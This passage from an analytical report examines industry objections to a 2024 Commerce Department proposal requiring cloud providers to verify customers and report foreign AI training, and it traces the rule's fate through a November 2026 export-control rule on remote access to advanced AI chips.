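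The coalition also warned that the market for stolen identities would grow, which is plausible, but nobody estimated by how much. It attributed to NSTAC the view that KYC could do "more harm than good", although NSTAC was reporting what several briefers had said.

There was less evidence that providers would lose customers. The coalition gave no sales figures. One NSTAC briefer reported a significant loss of business in a country that had imposed KYC requirements, because customers did not want to provide the extra information. Other briefers worried that Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most. They also thought Europeans might see the checks as a new form of American surveillance, only months after the European Commission had approved a new agreement on data transfers to the United States. The coalition seems right that providers would lose customers, but how many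 was unknown.

Attackers might also move to foreign providers. The coalition presented this as a drawback, because those providers may not cooperate with American investigators. NSTAC gave a more balanced account, noting that the move would create different "challenges and opportunities" for agencies depending on whether they relied on domestic legal process or collected intelligence abroad.

The coalition supported its concern for people under repressive governments with more reasoning than evidence. At least one NSTAC briefer shared this concern, explaining that such users might fear their own security services would obtain the data. Neither the coalition nor NSTAC estimated how many people would give up a service because of this fear. The risk would have depended heavily on whether the final rule covered VPNs.

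### The "arbitrary and capricious" argument

The coalition based a legal argument on its complaints about cost and evidence. Under the APA, courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court said in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that a rule can be arbitrary or capricious if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or explained its decision in a way that contradicted the evidence before it. The i2Coalition argued that the Department had done both.

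The coalition's argument about costs was serious, because the Department had not counted the engineering work or estimated how many customers the identity checks would drive away. But the coalition asked for more proof of benefits than courts usually require. Agencies do not always have to put a dollar value on benefits, and judges often defer to the government's predictions about national security. The Department still had to explain why it expected the checks to help, and its preamble did not discuss NSTAC's finding.

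The Department said it could not choose to do nothing, because both executive orders required it to propose regulations. That requirement would not by itself have justified adopting the proposal. Courts generally review final rules, so the Department still had time to revise its estimates and respond to NSTAC.

### The changes the coalition wanted

If the Department went ahead with the rule, the coalition wanted several safe harbors and more time for companies to comply. The safe harbors would have been open to any provider whose policies or contracts let it suspend customers it had reason to believe were acting illegally. Many hosts probably had such terms already.

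The broadest safe harbor would have exempted mass-market products, meaning those designed, marketed and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. Providers would not have had to spend $39 to check a customer who pays $5 a month, and companies that mainly sell cheap virtual servers would have avoided most of the rule's burden. But those servers are also just what an attacker needs to disguise traffic for a few days, so exempting them would have defeated much of the rule's purpose.

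For other products, a provider could have treated a customer as a US person on the basis of any one of three things:

- an American IP address at sign-up;
- an American billing address;
- the customer's own certification.

The provider would then not have had to ask about beneficial owners. Using location made some sense, because the draft counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, but an IP address shows only where a connection appears to come from. A foreign attacker could have passed this test by using a VPN with an American server, and the coalition had itself warned that attackers could easily hide their location. A test that required several signals to agree and rejected known VPN addresses would have been harder to evade and still fairly cheap.

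The safe harbor for foreign companies was also weak. A provider would have met its duty to obtain ownership information by asking at least twice around sign-up and once a year after that. Emails would have been enough, and a company could have kept its servers without answering any of them.

The coalition had better suggestions for the ADP, the abuse-prevention program that could exempt a provider from the customer identification rules. To qualify, a provider would have had to identify warning signs of malicious activity, look for them and respond. NSTAC had favored a similar approach. It recommended that government and industry agree on best practices before the Department imposed identity checks, and suggested that providers following those practices could earn the exemption.

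The coalition feared that an ADP would be more work than a CIP. It noted that the draft's warning signs included suspicious identity documents or personal data, which a provider would see only if it collected them. This was a minor problem, because the draft listed them as one example alongside unusual account activity and reports from victims. The coalition was more persuasive about procedure. It asked for a timetable for decisions and examples of acceptable programs. It also asked for revocation standards and an appeal process, because the Department could revoke an exemption "at any time". A small host would have had little reason to invest in an ADP without knowing when it would get an answer or how long the exemption would last.

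The coalition also wanted a provider's exemption to cover all its resellers automatically. Under the draft, the Secretary would have made a separate finding for each foreign reseller. That would have been slow for a provider with dozens of them, and the draft already expected a provider's ADP to address abuse through its foreign resellers' accounts. The automatic exemption would have been reasonable if the provider could show it detected abuse on resold servers as reliably as on servers it rented out directly.

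## The wider response and the fate of the rule, April 2024 to December 2026

On the day the coalition filed its own comments, it also signed a three-page letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo with ten other associations. One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, posted the letter on its website (CCIA, 2024). The others included the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Information Technology Industry Council and business groups from Japan and Germany.

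The letter was milder than the coalition's filing. It asked the Department to reconsider the CIP and put more weight on the ADP, the exemption for providers that detect and stop abuse, but did not ask it to withdraw the proposal. The associations cited NSTAC's finding that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse. They added that many of their members already analyzed customers' behavior for signs of risk and responded quickly to incidents. If so, some large providers might have qualified for the exemption without much new work, which would help explain why they preferred it.

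The associations also wanted the Department to split the rule in two and rework the AI reporting requirement separately. They suggested limiting the reports to "countries of concern", so that a British or Japanese company could train a model on American servers without its cloud provider having to tell the US government.

The history of the draft supports the request for a split. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, reported that the Department sent its draft to the White House for review on August 16, 2023, about eleven weeks before Biden signed the AI order. The government's regulatory agenda for that fall described a rule implementing three sections of Trump's 2021 order and did not mention AI. The Department therefore seems to have added the AI duties while the White House was reviewing the rest. That may be why it left the technical threshold for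 later.

### Where the trade groups differed

BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, also wanted separate rules, but it was more open to checking AI customers. It wrote that KYC requirements "can play an important role" if they aim at the most capable models. It suggested requiring reports only when a foreign customer's use of computing power reaches a set, very high threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. BSA admitted that this would catch some customers who were not training AI and miss some powerful smaller models, but still preferred it to the subjective test in the draft.

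BSA wanted customers to file the AI reports themselves. This would have solved one of the coalition's problems, since providers often lack the required details. But the US government would have had trouble penalizing a foreign company that filed a false report or none at all, so providers would probably still have needed some role, such as refusing to rent large clusters to customers who had not filed.

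The two groups also disagreed about how much the definition of an IaaS product covered. The i2Coalition thought it could cover "virtually any service provided over the Internet" that lets users enter information. BSA thought it already excluded finished software, such as webmail, and platforms that give developers a ready-made set of tools, and asked the Department only to make this explicit. Such a large disagreement between two industry groups suggests that the definition was unclear. But BSA's reading is doubtful for platforms, because developers normally run their own code on them. BSA's proposed wording might have exempted products like Cloudflare's Workers.

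BSA accepted that there might be a CIP and proposed edits to it:

- let customers use their accounts while the provider verifies them;
- stop asking where a customer will use the product, since one customer may connect from dozens of places;
- replace annual certifications with notices of significant changes;
- keep records for at most 90 days, not two years.

The first three would have saved work without hindering investigators much, but the fourth would have defeated much of the purpose of keeping records. If a victim discovered a break-in six months after the attacker had abandoned the server, the provider might already have deleted the attacker's details.

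The U.S. Chamber of Commerce went further than the coalition. Voci (2024), writing for the Chamber, urged the government to revise or rescind Trump's order itself. If the Department kept the CIP, the Chamber wanted it to cover only customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt customers from allies and major trading partners. Either limit would have reduced friction with Europe but given attackers more nationalities to fake. The Chamber had argued that identity checks fail because attackers lie about who and where they are.

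The Chamber was more convincing when it pointed out that banks verify customers with the help of international agreements and common standards, and that cloud companies have nothing similar. It also observed that small providers may avoid looking for abuse on their servers because finding it can expose them to legal and reputational trouble. That is a fair point, but it is also a reason to doubt that these providers would adopt good practices voluntarily.

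In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*, CCIA made the same two arguments about IEEPA as the coalition. It also cited an attack that identity checks would have missed. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had hidden its activity behind hijacked routers, modems and security cameras, so there was no rental customer to identify. This example is little evidence about attackers who do rent servers.

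CCIA's best practical argument was that providers would stop offering many free or low-cost services if they had to pay for identity checks on the users. These services include protecting small websites and charities against denial-of-service attacks and supplying the certificates that encrypt web traffic. Even the Department's figure of $39 per check would be a lot to spend on a customer who pays nothing. The risk again depended on the definition, because the Department's preamble covered content delivery networks and proxies, which often provide protection against these attacks.

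Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, shared the coalition's worry about losing customers. Friedman (2024) reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* that the company had warned that customers might move to foreign providers or to "less secure on-premises infrastructure", meaning servers they run themselves. Amazon had also helped lead the NSTAC study, so its comments should not count as independent confirmation of the study's findings.

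### A conflict with an older privacy law

Aside from the IEEPA objections, several commenters raised a problem with the AI reports under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act restricts what companies that store or process customers' data may tell the government about those customers without legal process, such as a subpoena. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) argued that the AI reporting duty "directly conflicts" with the act. The initiative brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors. BSA and the joint letter raised the same issue.

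The objection was serious because a regulation cannot override a statute, and according to the initiative the Department had not explained how providers could obey both. The act allows a provider to disclose records with the customer's consent, so providers might have made consent a condition of renting large clusters. The Department would have had to decide whether consent obtained this way was enough.

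The identity checks were less of a problem because providers would have kept most of those records until investigators requested them through legal process. The annual certifications might have been harder to defend because each would have named the provider's foreign resellers, who are also customers.

### Making the exemption the main route

The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank, was already studying how providers could earn the exemption when the comment period closed. Its *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) recommended that "the presumption be flipped", so that providers would normally run an ADP and fall back on identity checks only if that failed. The institute expected attackers to get around the checks by paying Americans to open accounts or by inventing American identities. It thought the checks would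 be "a mere inconvenience" for government-backed hackers.

The draft already mentioned a consortium in which providers would work together against abuse, and the institute was especially interested in this option. It hoped that foreign providers in allied countries might join voluntarily. This would have been an advantage over the CIP, which could reach foreign companies only if they resold American products.

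It asked for much the same procedural changes as the coalition, including minimum standards and a chance to fix problems before losing the exemption. It also wanted the Department to pause the one-year deadline for setting up a CIP while a provider made a good-faith effort to build an ADP. That was sensible, since a small host can hardly afford to build both. But unless the pause had a time limit, a provider could have spent years on an unsuccessful ADP before starting on its CIP.

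The institute had less to lose from the rule than the trade groups did, but it had consulted industry for its study and was working with the Cyber Threat Alliance, which signed the joint letter.

### Support for checking customers

Among the proposal's supporters, the Motion Picture Association wanted broad checks that could help it find the operators of pirate sites, while some AI policy researchers wanted narrow ones. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which proposed checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

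Egan and Heim argued that this would give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI and close a gap in export controls, which limited shipments of advanced chips to China but mostly not the rental of those chips to Chinese companies. They also thought cloud controls could be more precise, because a provider can limit a customer's computing or cut it off at any time, while a government cannot easily recall a chip after the sale.

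Microsoft had also proposed KYC duties in 2023 for data centers that train powerful AI models. This was compatible with NSTAC's doubts about identity checks, because the argument for checking large AI customers does not support checking everybody who rents a $5 server. Few customers rent tens of thousands of AI chips, and their contracts are very large, so a provider can afford to investigate each one.

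### What happened to the proposal

The Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. Searches for its identification number, RIN 0694-AJ35, find neither a final rule nor a withdrawal notice. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed in March 2025. An agency can leave a proposal open for years, and companies have no duties under it unless the agency issues a final rule.

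More recent government lists show no sign of progress on the proposal, but they are weak evidence that it had stalled. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, a White House list of 173 rules awaiting review in late October 2026, did not include it. The list also omitted the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on AI chips, which came out less than four weeks later, in November 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 listed AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones as the Bureau's three priorities. It described only the most important planned rules, so the cloud proposal could have been on the full agenda.

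To revive the proposal, the Department would have to renumber it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the regulations in 15 CFR part 7, where the new rule would have gone, to part 791.

Reviving the whole proposal would also be difficult without Biden's AI order, which Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instructions behind two of the proposed duties: the AI reports and the requirement to make foreign resellers verify their customers. It also removed the temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Three days later, Trump told officials to review actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's AI policy. These steps did not automatically withdraw the proposal.

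Trump's 2021 order, which required the identity checks, appears to be still in force. Biden did not revoke it when he took office. The order's IEEPA powers depend on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which would have lapsed without a renewal. The Federal Register's contents for March 27, 2026, reproduced by vLex (2026), include a continuation of that emergency. The continuation does not prove that the order stands, but the Department could probably still issue a rule on identity checks alone.

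Industry opposition may have contributed to the delay, but no public statement from the Department shows that it did. The Biden administration did not issue a final rule in the almost nine months between the comment deadline and the change of president. The objections might be the reason, or the work might just have been slow, as the White House had taken five months to review the proposal. For the delay after January 2025, the revocation of the AI order and the new administration's priorities are at least as plausible as industry opposition.

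### Export controls and the cloud

The government meanwhile used export controls to pursue one of the rule's aims, controlling foreigners' use of American computing power for AI. These had mostly not applied to the cloud. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau concluded in 2009 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A company that needed a license to ship a chip to China could therefore generally let a Chinese customer use the same chip remotely in another country.

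In May 2025, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. In guidance the same month, it warned chip sellers that they might need a license to supply a foreign cloud provider. This applied if the seller knew that the provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance also listed warning signs for sellers to look for, and it placed few restrictions on ordinary commercial training.

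Members of Congress wanted the Department to have direct power over remote use of controlled chips. Their bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in September 2024 but expired with that Congress. The House passed a new version in January 2026.

The rules on selling chips to China also came to include customer checks. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how the Bureau reviews applications to export certain chips. The law firm Pillsbury listed the recipient's KYC procedures among the requirements. The Bureau wanted these procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips.

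### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security went much further in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, one that applies at once while the agency collects comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

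The rule requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the company knows two things about the data center that will use them:

- it will provide computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, a group that includes China;
- the amount will exceed 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP).

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The temporary test in Biden's order required a cluster of roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s.

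Biden's threshold covered a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train on such a cluster. At 8-bit precision and full speed, 760 H100s would need more than two years to do that. The 2026 threshold depends only on how much computing power a data center provides, so it can apply to companies that run existing models and never train one.

This makes the new rule easier to apply in one respect, because a data center can count the chips it rents to a customer without finding out what the customer runs on them. But the Bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", which online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show people. A data center that wants to rely on this exemption will need to know what its customer is running, which is the problem the coalition raised in 2024.

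The rule also makes it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing work among data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Biden's temporary test had counted only machines in a single data center. Under the new rule, a data center that buys its chips for European customers but later rents enough of them to a Chinese company to cross the threshold needs a license at that point. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one.

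The Bureau requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories. They must check whether persons in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries have any direct or indirect ownership or control of their customers. This is a form of KYC, but it concerns a company's nationality and owners, and a host does not have to identify each person who rents a small server.

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
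|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | Mainly chip exporters and overseas data centers |
| Customers of concern | Any foreign person | Companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or with an ultimate parent there |
| AI threshold | Left to later notices; temporarily 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster | 12,000,000 TPP |
| Ownership checks | Owners of at least 25 percent, and anyone with substantial control | Any direct or indirect ownership or control from those countries |
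| Consequence for AI customers | A report to the Department | A license, which the Department can refuse |
| Legal basis | IEEPA and two executive orders | Export Administration Regulations |

The new rule is stricter about AI but leaves out parts of the 2024 proposal. It applies to data centers abroad, so it apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to check that company's identity. The new rule also does not cover a hacker who rents a virtual private server for a weekend.

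The change of legal basis would also make the coalition's complaints about "interpretive rules" and "arbitrary" cost estimates much harder to bring against the 2026 rule. The Export Administration Regulations rest mainly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress exempted the Department's decisions from most of the APA, including its provisions on advance comments and judicial review.

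The i2Coalition does not appear to have responded publicly to the November rule. Few of its members are likely to rent hundreds of advanced chips to Chinese companies from data centers abroad. Any that do can send the Bureau comments until January 19, 2027, but they must already comply with the rule.
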